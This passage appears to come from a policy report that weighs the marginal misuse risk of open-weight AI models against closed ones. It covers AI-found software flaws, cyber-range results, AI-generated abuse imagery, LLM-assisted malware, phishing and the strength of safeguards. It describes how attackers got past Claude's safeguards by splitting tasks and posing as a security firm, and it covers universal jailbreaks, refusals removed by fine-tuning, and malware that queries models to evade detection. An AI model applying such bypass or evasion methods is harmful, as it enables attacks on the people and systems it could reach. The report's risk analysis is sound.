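OpenAI has a comparable programme called Daybreak. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that both companies require organisations to register before using the models that are best at exploiting flaws. Even Z.ai let selected security partners use GLM-5.3 before it published the weights. Kapoor and colleagues assumed correctly on the narrow question of who would get access first.

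Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) notes that researchers could already find many of the same bugs without a model like Mythos. The security firm Aisle claimed that its own AI system did better than Mythos in several tests. If that is right, the defenders' head start helped them less than it seems, and a comparable open-weight model would also help attackers less than it seems.

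The programmes also left out many defenders. Baptista and Chen report Z.ai's argument that advanced cyber-defence tools should be available to open-source developers and smaller security teams, not controlled by a few closed-model companies. Z.ai was promoting its own model, but it had a point. A volunteer who maintains widely used software needs to find its flaws as much as a bank does, and an open-weight model may be the strongest tool that person can get.

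By June, some observers thought the window had already closed. Uren (2026) argued in a newsletter on the website Lawfare that advances in open-weight models had made the debate about restricting Mythos moot. In the same week, the heads of the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, urged organisations to prepare. The timeline "is not years, it is months", according to the agencies' *The AI shift in cyber risk*. Uren's conclusion seems too strong, because even a few months help a defender who can find a flaw, fix it and get the fix installed in that time.

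### The PHP flaws of October 2026

An estimated 70% of websites run on the programming language PHP. In August 2026 the security firm Calif found a flaw in PHP that let an outsider run code on almost any server using it, without logging in. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Calif found the flaw with help from GPT-5.6 Sol during an audit of PHP's source code that OpenAI paid for. Google's Wiz team, using GPT-5.6 Sol and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, independently found that flaw and a second one weeks later. The PHP project published fixes for both on 21 October.

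Someone leaked the flaws a day before their planned disclosure, according to Poireault's *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch* (2026). The cyber agencies of the EU and the UK advised organisations to take systems offline, and many did. Popular AI's *PHP2Shell* (2026) points out that these shutdowns were precautions and don't show that anyone had hacked the sites.

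However, several security companies saw attempts to exploit the flaws before the fixes came out, according to Arghire's *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors* (2026). InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that Amazon recorded one four days before the fixes. That attempt apparently came before the leak too, so either word had spread earlier or somebody else had found a flaw. By 26 October attackers had broken into a researcher's decoy servers, but nobody had reported mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (October 2026).

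Overall, the defenders succeeded. The flaws had gone unfixed for years, and researchers who wanted them fixed seem to have found them before criminals did. OpenAI called the episode a "Defender's Window", in which AI finds serious flaws first.

But better access to tools explains little of that success. Calif wrote that it had used only generally available models and no special tooling, so a criminal could have bought access to the same models. It thought knowing PHP's history mattered more than the model. The defenders' advantages were expertise and a sponsor. This fits the other half of the 2024 assumption, that defenders would invest in using the tools. OpenAI has since committed $1 billion to subsidised access for defenders with few resources.

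#### Would a lag of months have been enough?

GPT-5.6 Sol was in use by July 2026, so an open-weight model that matched it four to seven months later would arrive between November 2026 and February 2027. The PHP fixes came out on 21 October, which would give website owners between a few weeks and about four months to install them before anyone could use such a model to search for the same flaws.

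That is enough time for a well-run company, but others would probably miss the deadline. InfoQ describes operators who spent the day of the release working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the update and how to tell whether it had installed. Giving a security firm early access to a better model does little to help an organisation that doesn't know what software it runs.

### Fixes that reveal the flaw

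The calculation above assumes that an attacker has to discover the flaw unaided. Once developers publish a fix, anyone can study what changed and work out what the flaw was. An attacker then needs a much less capable model than the one that found the flaw.

Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested this with GLM-5.3 and the Firefox web browser. Mozilla publishes Firefox's fixes in its source code before it ships them to users. The researchers had GLM-5.3 try to attack six versions released between 17 September and 26 October, using only information that was public when each version came out. The model produced a working attack on all six. Each attack would have let an attacker read files on a user's computer if the user opened a malicious web page.

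Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing. The researchers allowed up to 48 hours, and the fastest attempt took 12. They spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work, including preliminary tests and building a realistic offline environment, so a beginner could not have repeated it for $1,000. GLM-5.3 also failed against Google Chrome, on which they spent about as much. But they had an unsophisticated hacker in mind as the attacker, and they write that such attacks used to require a lot of time and expertise, or special access to advanced models.

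This is the best evidence so far that an open-weight model adds risk in this area. It meets part of the test that Kapoor and colleagues set, because it shows a model doing something that fuzzers and Metasploit don't do for an unskilled user. It lacks the closed-model comparison, because Ament and colleagues did not report whether a public closed model would have produced the same attacks or refused. They presented their work as a security exercise, and none of the companies through which they used GLM-5.3 blocked it. Kapoor and colleagues had warned in 2024 that legitimate and malicious searches for flaws are hard to tell apart.

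The attacks on the most recent versions of Firefox relied partly on an unpublished flaw that the model had found. The researchers reported the flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it on 27 October. The researchers recommend that developers keep security fixes private until they can ship them, and ship them faster. Firefox and Chrome already release updates every week, but a model that needs 12 hours to develop an attack can still finish before the next update.

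### Has the balance between attack and defence shifted?

Closed models have become much better at cyberattacks. AISI wrote that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both released to testers or customers by April 2026, brought some of the largest jumps in cyber capability it had seen since it began testing in 2023. The table shows the pace of change in results on The Last Ones. It combines figures from Blockport's *Claude Mythos completes simulated attack, solves 73% of CTFs* with those from AISI's later tests, including its joint assessment of Kimi K3 with CAISI.

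| Model | Date | Weights | Average steps completed (of 32) | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Closed | 16 | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | Closed | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | Open | 11 | – |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Open | 17 | 1 of 10 |
| Best closed models in the K3 assessment | July 2026 | Closed | 28.5 | – |

The Last Ones was a small, weakly defended network, so AISI built harder ones in consultation with the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The hardest is Zero Energy. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), it has stronger security controls and its designers did not plant a way in, so a model has to find a route that the designers may not know about.

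GPT-6.2 Astra broke into Zero Energy in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol, which had led The Last Ones in July, failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the model's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The speed of progress surprised the testers, according to Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

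The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended.

A second evaluator, Irregular, found a similar jump on real software and hardware. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that success rates rose between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra from 14% to 63% on the easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on the medium ones and from 17% to 39% on the hard ones. Neither model solved any challenge in the hardest category, "Elite".

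OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol "High" for cyber capability, one level below "Critical". OpenAI defines a Critical model as one that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets from a general instruction. Before Astra's release, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached that level, and AISI thinks the Zero Energy result supports the Critical rating.

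None of this measures the balance between attack and defence, which also depends on how defenders use the same models. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, a joint project with the NCSC, describes how defenders could use AI to strengthen systems before an attack, detect intrusions and automate their response. Zero Energy had nobody detecting intrusions or responding to them. A fairer test would put an AI defender on the network. It would also test the 2024 argument that defenders benefit from having better access to their own systems.

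There is still good reason to doubt that the balance has stayed the same. Attackers can use a new ability the day it becomes available, but defenders have to write fixes, test them and persuade millions of people to install them. The Five Eyes agencies similarly wrote that AI would improve defence "over time" but was already speeding up attacks. Any advantage to attackers may well be temporary, because software that AI has searched thoroughly should contain fewer flaws, and defenders could end up better off than before. Ament and colleagues, whose experiment looks bad for defenders, explicitly make no claim about the overall balance. The 2024 assumption is therefore unproven for current models and too uncertain to support a verdict of low risk.

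### If the lag holds

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. If open models trail closed ones by four to seven months in cyber capability, an open-weight model that can break into a network like Zero Energy should appear between March and June 2027.

Open-weight models have largely repeated the April jump, although AISI had warned in July that they might not. Kimi K3 completed a single attack about three months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, but its average was still well below Mythos Preview's. GLM-5.3 followed in August, and Anthropic considered its skill at building attacks comparable.

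Open-weight models could take longer to reach the next step. GPT-5.6 Sol was well ahead of every open-weight model on The Last Ones in July and still failed Zero Energy completely, so open-weight models are far from passing it. Pukar Hamal, who runs the security company SecurityPal AI, told Axios that China lacks the advanced chips and the data to build a competitive frontier model. Developers could also decide to keep such a model closed. Z.ai's delay lasted only two weeks, but it showed that at least one Chinese company will hold back weights because of cyber risk.

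The lag could also shrink. Z.ai announced the much stronger GLM-5.3 about two months after it released GLM-5.2. GLM-5.3 can already copy published fixes for Firefox, so an attacker who needs only that doesn't have to wait for an open-weight model as capable as Astra.

AISI switched off GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards for its December test. The result is therefore a poor guide to what an ordinary customer can do with the model, but a much better guide to what anyone could do with an open-weight model of the same ability, because users could remove its safeguards. The NCSC responded that organisations must reassess their resilience now (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). A few months is not much time to do so, given how long some operators took to find out whether they used PHP.

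## Which kinds of misuse appeared, and did they involve open-weight models?

Records of actual misuse provide a check on the 2024 judgements separate from capability tests, which measure what a model could help someone do. The records support some of those judgements better than others. The 2024 authors found considerable added risk in sexual imagery, and open-weight models still do their clearest harm there. In the hacking and influence campaigns that companies have described in public, the attackers mostly used closed models. These reports may understate the misuse of open-weight models, because developers can monitor how people use their closed models but nobody can monitor a model running on a criminal's own computer.

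Judging marginal risk from a misuse case requires knowing whether the model was open or closed, what it contributed, and what the offender could have used instead. Public reports seldom discuss the alternatives, so readers usually have to work them out themselves.

### Why the 2024 authors singled out sexual imagery

Fake nudes are older than generative AI. Kapoor and colleagues noted that people had long made them with Photoshop, and that users of one Telegram bot had made more than 100,000 sexualised images of women with older machine-learning methods. Open-weight image models also let anyone with the weights fine-tune a model to depict a particular person, and once the fine-tuned model was online, people with no technical skill could use it.

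Closed models were a poor substitute, because their developers could block such requests. Stability AI also put a filter on Stable Diffusion, but it published the weights in August 2022 and users easily bypassed the filter. Many image models could run on an iPhone or a MacBook, so Kapoor and colleagues thought it was generally not feasible to stop them spreading. They thought it was more promising to act against models tailored for this purpose and against the images themselves. They also assumed that people would keep misusing the models already in circulation, even if later ones had robust safeguards.

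That assumption has held up. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues write in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic CSAM. Four of them also co-wrote the 2024 paper.

### The figures for 2025 and 2026

The best regular figures come from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds CSAM online. It identified 8,029 realistic AI-generated CSAM images and videos in 2025, 14% more than in 2024 (*‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high*, 2026).

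The total rose only modestly because the number of still images fell by about a third in 2025 while the number of videos rose sharply. The still-image figures are approximate, calculated by subtracting the videos from the totals.

| Period | Still images | Videos |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | about 7,000 | 13 |
| 2025 | about 4,500 | 3,443 |
| January to June 2026 | 6,310 | – |

The 2026 figure comes from Pandey's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026). It covers only still images, as InternetUA notes in *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми* (2026), so comparing it with the 8,029 items of 2025 would understate the rise. The monthly rate of still images nearly tripled from 2025 to 2026.

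These are counts of what analysts found. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* explains that the totals depend partly on where its analysts look and what the public reports to them. A change in search habits could easily produce a 14% increase, but is much less likely to explain a rise from 13 videos to 3,443.

The totals do not separate the material by model, so the evidence for a link to open weights comes from what the analysts saw. According to the Internet Watch Foundation, several open-source video models released in 2025 immediately became popular with offenders. The charity says only that these models may have contributed to the rise. Its analysts also read conversations on the dark web, where one offender marvelled at "just how uncensored" the technology was and looked forward to editing and fine-tuning it. An offender can do that freely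 with downloaded weights, but not with a service whose developer checks what people make. This evidence is indirect, but all of it suggests a link to open-weight models.

The severity of AI-generated videos makes it doubtful that synthetic material only replaces material offenders would have found anyway. The IWF placed 65% of the AI-generated videos of 2025 in the most serious category under UK law, compared with 43% of other criminal videos. Much of the synthetic material also draws on pictures of real children. As Thiel and colleagues warned in 2023, realistic fakes also make it harder for investigators to find the real children who need help.

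In the first half of 2026, British children made 420 reports of nude or sexual images of themselves that they believed someone had faked, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (2026). Some of these images may come from ordinary editing software. But "nudifying" apps have improved, and the IWF reports that some can now turn a public photograph of anyone into a sexual video. A 2023 study by Lakatos, which Kapoor and colleagues assessed, attributed the growth of such services to open-weight models.

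Britain has since adopted the kind of measure that Kapoor and colleagues considered feasible. InternetUA reports that the law bans adapting a model to produce CSAM or distributing such a model, and that developing one can carry up to five years in prison. The law won't remove the copies that offenders already have, but it gives the police and hosting sites a reason to act against the tailored models, which make the technology easy for beginners to use.

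### Does the Grok case undermine the finding?

The best counterexample involves Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that runs on a closed model. In late December 2025 and early January 2026, users of the social network X asked Grok to undress women and girls in photographs, which they could do without downloading a model or learning to use one. Grok generated these pictures on a large scale and posted them publicly, and many showed real people in underwear or bikinis.

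Bommasani and colleagues had thought that the safeguards and monitoring of closed models worked relatively well here. Grok shows that this depends on whether the company chooses to block these requests. While Grok was producing such pictures, open-weight models added little for people who wanted them, so the marginal risk of open weights was lower.

After governments protested, X limited Grok's image editing to paying users and then announced that it would block edits that put real people in revealing clothes. However well these restrictions worked, xAI could apply them to everybody at once only because Grok was closed. Stability AI cannot do that for the copies of Stable Diffusion on people's laptops. Users of a downloaded model can also make much more extreme images than Grok's users generally could, which matters for the worst material that the IWF counts.

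Grok also spread the pictures, often directly below the victim's own post. Kapoor and colleagues had argued in 2024 that social media platforms could curb the distribution of such images even when nobody could stop their production. In this case, the platform and the image generator had the same owner, which for some days restricted neither production nor distribution. The case is evidence against the idea that closed models are inherently safe, which Kapoor and colleagues had also warned against. It is much weaker evidence against their finding that open-weight image models add considerable risk.

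### Hacking with open-weight models

Since 2024, Google, Anthropic and other companies have published many reports of attackers using AI, but few of the well-documented cases involve a named open-weight model.

The clearest case involving an open-weight model dates from June 2025. APT28, a hacking group backed by the Russian government, used a data-stealing program called PROMPTSTEAL against Ukrainian targets, according to iTnews' *State-sponsored threat actors abuse Gemini AI, Google says*. The program posed as an image generator, according to Google Cloud. In the background, it prompted Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct for short Windows commands to collect documents and information about the computer. SecurityBrief New Zealand quotes Google as calling this its first observation of malware querying a language model in live operations.

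The case was new, but the model's contribution was small. Malware authors normally write such commands into the program beforehand, and APT28 had been stealing documents for years without help from a language model. Requesting the commands during the attack may make the program harder to recognise, because the commands can vary. A closed model could probably have supplied them too. Google found another program, PROMPTFLUX, that prompted Google's closed model, Gemini, to rewrite the program's code every hour to avoid detection. PROMPTFLUX was experimental and could not yet break into anything. A later Android program, PROMPTSPY, used Gemini to navigate the phone's screen.

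APT28 also gave up one of the main advantages of open weights, which is that no outside company has to be involved. Its program sent requests to Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models and could notice the traffic and cut it off. Running Qwen on the group's own server would have left less of a trail.

#### A prototype that looked like an attack

In August 2025 the security company ESET announced that it had discovered the first AI-powered ransomware, which it named PromptLock. Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment. PromptLock was a prototype that researchers at New York University had built for a study. It initially seemed to confirm fears about open weights because it used the smaller version of gpt-oss, which OpenAI had released three weeks earlier. By November, Google Cloud was listing it as a proof of concept.

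PromptLock therefore doesn't belong in a count of misuse. It is still evidence of the model's capability, because the model wrote scripts that could search a computer, copy files out and encrypt them. But criminals already had plenty of ransomware, so a model that writes it would help them only if the result were cheaper, harder to detect or easier for a beginner to use.

#### The larger cases involve closed models

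Anthropic reported the best-known AI-assisted espionage campaign in November 2025. A group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used Claude Code, Anthropic's closed coding agent, against about 30 organisations and broke into a few. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work. The attackers got past Claude's safeguards by splitting the operation into harmless-looking tasks and pretending to work for a security company. Claude also made mistakes, such as reporting passwords that did not work.

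This was a much bigger contribution than Qwen's. The group probably had no open-weight model that would have done as well. The UK AI Security Institute estimated that open-weight models released in 2025 trailed closed ones in cyber capability by six to ten months. Closed release had one advantage here, since Anthropic noticed the campaign, banned the accounts and told the victims.

A lead of that size does not last long. Uren describes a hack in which the attacker gave Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 only vague instructions and let them supply most of the expertise. He thinks the same person could now do as well with Qwen 3.6 on a local machine. This is a columnist's untested judgement, but it is plausible for simple attacks, since DeepSeek's V4-Pro roughly matched Opus 4.5 on the UK institute's narrow tasks. If Uren is right, banning the attacker's account would no longer stop the attack, though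 it would still be an inconvenience.

#### The flaw that an unknown model found

In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* described the first case in which Google believed criminals had used AI to develop an attack on a previously unknown flaw. The flaw let someone who already had a user's password skip the second login step in a popular administration tool. The criminals planned to exploit it on a large scale. Google worked with the tool's maker to fix it and may have prevented the attack.

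Google had high confidence that the criminals had used a language model, because the code was full of textbook-style explanations and gave the flaw an invented severity score. Google did not think the model was Gemini. Those clues aren't enough to tell whether the model had open weights.

The case does bear on the 2024 comparison with existing tools such as fuzzers. Fuzzers look for crashes, and this flaw caused none. A developer had wrongly assumed that certain users could be trusted, and the program ran as written. The Google Threat Intelligence Group considers leading language models good at spotting such errors and older tools poor at it. So a model probably gave these criminals help that older tools would not have, which is the kind of evidence that was missing in 2024.

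#### Why attackers still go to such trouble for closed models

The same report describes how state-backed and criminal groups get access to the best closed models. They register accounts automatically, share them, and route their requests through intermediaries to hide who is asking. One group linked to China had software for pooling Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts.

All this takes effort that a group satisfied with an open-weight model wouldn't need to make. The behaviour suggests that in early 2026 many serious attackers still found closed models better or more convenient, and that account bans hindered them without stopping them. But these observations predate GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, which are much better at cyberattacks than the open-weight models those groups chose not to use.

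In September 2026, *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (Townsend, 2026) reported that criminals and states were increasingly using AI to automate and scale their attacks. By November, Google had seen real intrusions that used frameworks for coordinating several AI agents, according to *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (Arghire, 2026). Such a framework can usually work with either open-weight or closed models, so its use in an attack doesn't show which kind the attacker chose.

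Among the attacks described here, only APT28's involved a named open-weight model. Criminals may have used the models of summer 2026 in attacks that haven't been reported yet, because threat reports appear well after the events. For example, the February 2026 edition of the Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) covered the last quarter of 2025. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 at the end of August, so the first good accounts of its misuse may not appear until 2027.

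### Disinformation: is distribution still the hard part?

In 2019 OpenAI released its GPT-2 models in stages, partly because it feared people would use them to write propaganda. It found no evidence of misuse during the release.

Reports from developers of closed models have since mostly supported the view of Bommasani and colleagues that spreading disinformation is harder than writing it. In May 2024 OpenAI described five covert campaigns that had used its models, and concluded that none had gained a meaningfully larger audience from them. Two years later, the Google Threat Intelligence Group found people working for Russian, Iranian, Chinese and Saudi interests using Google's models to research, write and translate political material. It had not found this material in circulation, and it saw no "breakthrough capabilities" for such campaigns.

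Better models had evidently made the work cheaper but not obviously more effective. This is decent evidence, although both companies were assessing misuse of their own products and couldn't see what people did with open-weight models. Audience size is also an imperfect measure, since a campaign may need to persuade only a small group.

Audio may be more useful to propagandists than text. Google linked one set of videos to Operation Overload, a pro-Russian campaign. The makers of the videos took real news reports and added false material in what seemed to be a clone of the journalist's voice. AI helped the campaign borrow the journalist's credibility, which even a well-written article can't easily do. The campaign had impersonated news organisations before, so Google considered this an improvement on an old tactic. Nobody has publicly established whether the voice model was open or closed.

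Writing and distribution were also separate jobs in the 2024 argument, but an AI agent that could run hundreds of believable accounts would make distribution easier too. Google reports that propagandists seem to be getting better at building tools for their work, which is a small step in that direction. If they automate distribution, open weights will be attractive because the developer cannot ban them. So far there is little evidence that they have automated it on a scale that matters.

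### Phishing: do filters still set the limit?

Bommasani and colleagues likewise thought that existing protections mattered more in phishing than the text of the email. Attackers have adopted AI to write phishing emails, and Google's *Our new report details the latest ways threat actors are misusing AI* (2026) mentions "super-realistic phishing scams". Attackers also use models to study their victims, for instance by mapping who works in a company's finance or security department, so they can write to the right person about a believable subject.

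An experiment by Fred Heiding and colleagues in 2024 suggests that better text and research do make phishing more effective. About 100 people received phishing emails. Roughly 12% clicked on the link in an ordinary one, and 54% clicked when a language model had researched the recipient and written the message. Human experts also achieved 54%, so the model's advantage was its far lower cost. The experiment measured clicks, which are only one step in a successful fraud, and did not test how many such emails a company's defences would stop.

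The claim that text hardly matters therefore looks wrong for targeted phishing. The claim about filters may still be right, but testing it requires data on how many AI-written messages get through and how much money people lose to them. Threat reports usually describe attackers' methods and leave out these figures.

Even if AI has made phishing much worse, open weights may have contributed little. Heiding and colleagues used closed models. A request for a polite email to an accountant looks like ordinary office work, so the developer of a closed model has trouble refusing it without annoying customers. An open-weight model may add a good deal of phishing risk compared with the technology of 2020, but it probably adds much less compared with a closed model, mainly by removing the chance that someone will notice a suspicious pattern of requests and close the account.

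### Voice cloning: still an open question

The 2023 brief left open whether voice cloning made scams worse, though a few seconds of audio from social media could already be enough to copy someone's voice.

In January 2024, shortly before the New Hampshire primary election, thousands of voters received a phone call in which a cloned voice of President Biden discouraged them from voting. The voice came from ElevenLabs, a closed service, which traced the recording to a customer and suspended the account. The call was not a financial scam, but the same method of tracing would work for one. The tracing came too late to prevent the calls, and it would not have worked if the caller had used an open-weight voice model at home.

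Ordinary scams are harder to study because the victim often has no recording and remembers only a frightening call from somebody who sounded like a relative. Investigators may never learn whether the caller used AI, let alone which model. So, as in 2023, nobody can say with confidence that cloned voices make scams more successful, or that open-weight models account for much of the damage.

### Why known cases undercount open-weight misuse

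Developers of closed models can investigate suspicious accounts and publish what they find, but developers of open-weight models normally have no accounts to investigate. Casper and colleagues add that even the scale of legitimate use is hard to track. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b alone had more than three million downloads a month from Hugging Face, and people have published thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned to remove safeguards. Most people presumably download these models for harmless reasons, but nobody knows how many do not.

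Suppose 100 criminals use closed models and another 100 run open-weight models on their own machines. Developers detect and report one in ten of the first group, and investigators identify the model in one in a hundred cases from the second. The public record would then contain ten closed cases and one open case, even though both kinds of misuse were equally common. The record would look the same if 1,000 criminals ran open-weight models and investigators identified the model in one in a thousand cases. These figures are invented, and no one knows the real ones, so no one can correct the counts by scaling them.

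The problem is smaller when the harm leaves evidence. The IWF can count an illegal image without access to anyone's computer, which may be one reason the case against open-weight models is strongest for sexual imagery. A hacked company can tell that someone stole its files, but it usually can't tell which model, if any, helped the thief. Misuse of hosted models, as in the PROMPTSTEAL case, falls somewhere in between.

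Misuse of closed models also goes unrecorded, because attackers hide behind shared accounts and companies choose what to publish about their own products. But local use of open-weight models is much harder to see, so a list of known incidents almost certainly understates their share.

Total losses are a better guide to harm than the number of named models. If open-weight models had already caused a huge rise in successful break-ins, victims would have noticed the break-ins even without knowing the cause. Loss totals therefore limit how large the hidden harm can be. They can't rule out a moderate increase, because crime also changes for other reasons, and they help little with models that have been public for only a few months. Casper and colleagues call for better forensic methods for tracing models and their uses, which would make the comparison much easier.

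The table compares the 2023 and 2024 judgements with the record. The last column gives a rough level of confidence that each judgement still holds for the open-weight models of late 2026.

| Misuse vector | Judgement in 2023–24 | Recorded misuse since then | Confidence that it still holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCII | Open-weight models add considerable risk | Nudifying tools have improved; closed Grok also produced such images on a large scale | Fairly high |
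| CSAM | Open-weight models make it substantially easier to produce | AI videos found by the IWF rose from 13 to 3,443 in a year; analysts link the rise to open models | High |
| Finding software flaws | Open-weight models add little risk | Criminals found an unknown flaw with an unidentified model | Low |
| Malware | No verdict | APT28 used a hosted Qwen model for a minor task; PromptLock was academic research | No judgement to test |
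| Disinformation | Distribution matters more than writing | Many campaigns use AI, with no reported breakthrough; most known cases involve closed models | Moderate |
| Phishing | Filters and other protections matter more than the text | Targeted emails have become cheaper and more convincing; good data on losses are lacking | Low to moderate |
| Voice-cloning scams | Unclear whether cloning makes scams worse | Individual cases, often with no known model | High that it remains unclear |

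## Did stronger safeguards on closed models change the comparison?

An attacker using a closed model may face refusals, filters and account bans, but one with downloaded weights can train away the refusals and run the model without filters or an account. In 2023 this difference hardly mattered because closed models' safeguards were so easy to defeat, and Kapoor and colleagues were right to warn against assuming that a closed release was safer. Several closed developers have since made their models much harder to misuse, especially for biology and cyberattacks, while the leading open-weight models have gained little protection that survives release. The marginal risk of open weights has therefore probably risen relative to the best-guarded closed models, even though open-weight models are still a few months behind.

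### Why marginal risk can rise while the lag stays the same

Suppose 1,000 people a year try to use a closed model for an attack. Of those who get past its safeguards, 20% succeed. The rest switch to an open-weight model that is six months behind, and 10% of them succeed. If no such model exists, they give up. The table compares weak safeguards, which stop 100 of the 1,000, with strong ones, which stop 800. All the numbers are invented.

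| | Weak safeguards | Strong safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| People the closed model stops | 100 | 800 |
| Successful attacks with the closed model | 180 | 40 |
| Successful attacks with the open-weight model | 10 | 80 |
| Total | 190 | 120 |

Compared with having only the closed model, the open release adds:

*marginal risk = people who try × share the closed model stops × success rate with the open-weight model*

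The marginal risk rises from 10 attacks to 80, although the lag and both models' abilities are the same in each column. The total number of attacks still falls, from 190 to 120, so a higher marginal risk doesn't mean the world has become more dangerous. But without the open release, the total would have fallen to 40.

Better safeguards on closed models matter little if the open-weight model is useless for the attack, because the terms multiply. This was roughly true of Llama 2 in most areas, but it is harder to say of GLM-5.3 in cyberattacks.

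Tse and colleagues apply similar reasoning to risk thresholds. They write that thresholds can be higher for closed models because safeguards and restricted access reduce the risk. Developers of open-weight models should therefore act on warning signs at a lower level of capability.

### How closed models became harder to misuse

The closed language models of 2023 relied heavily on refusal training, which was easy to undo. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) removed GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, using ten training examples and spending less than 20 cents.

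Developers have since added more defences around the model. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe Anthropic's filters, which are separate models that check each request and the answer as the main model writes it. In the team's test of 10,000 computer-written jailbreak attempts, 86% succeeded without the filters and 4.4% succeeded with them. The filters blocked an extra 0.38% of ordinary traffic and made the model about 24% more expensive to run.

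Anthropic then invited the public to break a demonstration version. Over about a week, 339 people spent an estimated 3,700 hours trying. Four passed all eight levels, and at least one found a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on nearly any forbidden question. Skilled people could therefore still beat the filters. Participants also had no reason to fear a ban or a police investigation.

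By December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. But while its experts needed only ten minutes to find one in biology for one model, they needed over seven hours for another model released six months later. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) also lists better methods for training safer models and monitoring their outputs among the year's important developments.

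Developers also began to check who their users were, so that they can apply looser restrictions to a security company than to an unknown user. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* cites Anthropic's identity-verification policy for Claude as an example. OpenAI requires organisations to register for its strongest hacking models. It also has a dedicated cyber model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, which it made more permissive in June 2026, according to Axios.

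#### Which closed model is the baseline?

Not every closed developer has built strong safeguards. The safety organisation FAR.AI got past those of xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro with hundreds of universal jailbreaks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Claude's safeguards have also failed in practice, as in the 2025 espionage campaign.

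An attacker can also choose among closed models, and will probably pick the one that gives the most help despite its safeguards. That may be a slightly weaker model with poor filters. If Grok 4.5 can do the job and a known jailbreak works on it, strong filters on Claude stop few people, and an equally capable open-weight model adds little risk. Comparing open-weight models only with Claude therefore tends to overstate their marginal risk. However, xAI and Google can fix a jailbreak when they learn of it, and each fix raises the marginal risk of open weights again.

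### How often do open-weight models refuse?

In Cisco's early test, DeepSeek's R1 refused none of the prompts. The test also covered closed models, and Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's o1-preview gave harmful answers to about 26% of the prompts. The gap between the two models was already large, although o1-preview's failure rate was still too high to call it secure.

CAISI found a larger gap in September 2025. R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models it tested, complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American reference models, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* adds that CAISI ran the downloaded weights rather than DeepSeek's own service, so any filters on that service did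 not affect the results.

The four American models in the evaluation included the open-weight gpt-oss, so this was not a clean comparison of open-weight and closed models. The gap mostly reflects how much effort each developer had put into refusals. That effort makes little difference if someone is willing to modify the weights, as OpenAI's own tests of gpt-oss had shown. The Commerce Secretary presented the evaluation as a contest of "American vs. adversary AI", which is also a reason for some caution, but the difference between 94% and 8% is too large to attribute to a slanted choice of tests.

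#### GLM-5.2

SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses AI risks, made a more direct comparison in 2026. The Next Web, citing TechCrunch, reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's offensive-cyber or dual-use biology tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber benchmark on it. SaferAI put GLM-5.2 only a few months behind Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 in these two areas. An open release adds the most risk when, as here, the model is only slightly less capable than a closed one but refuses far less.

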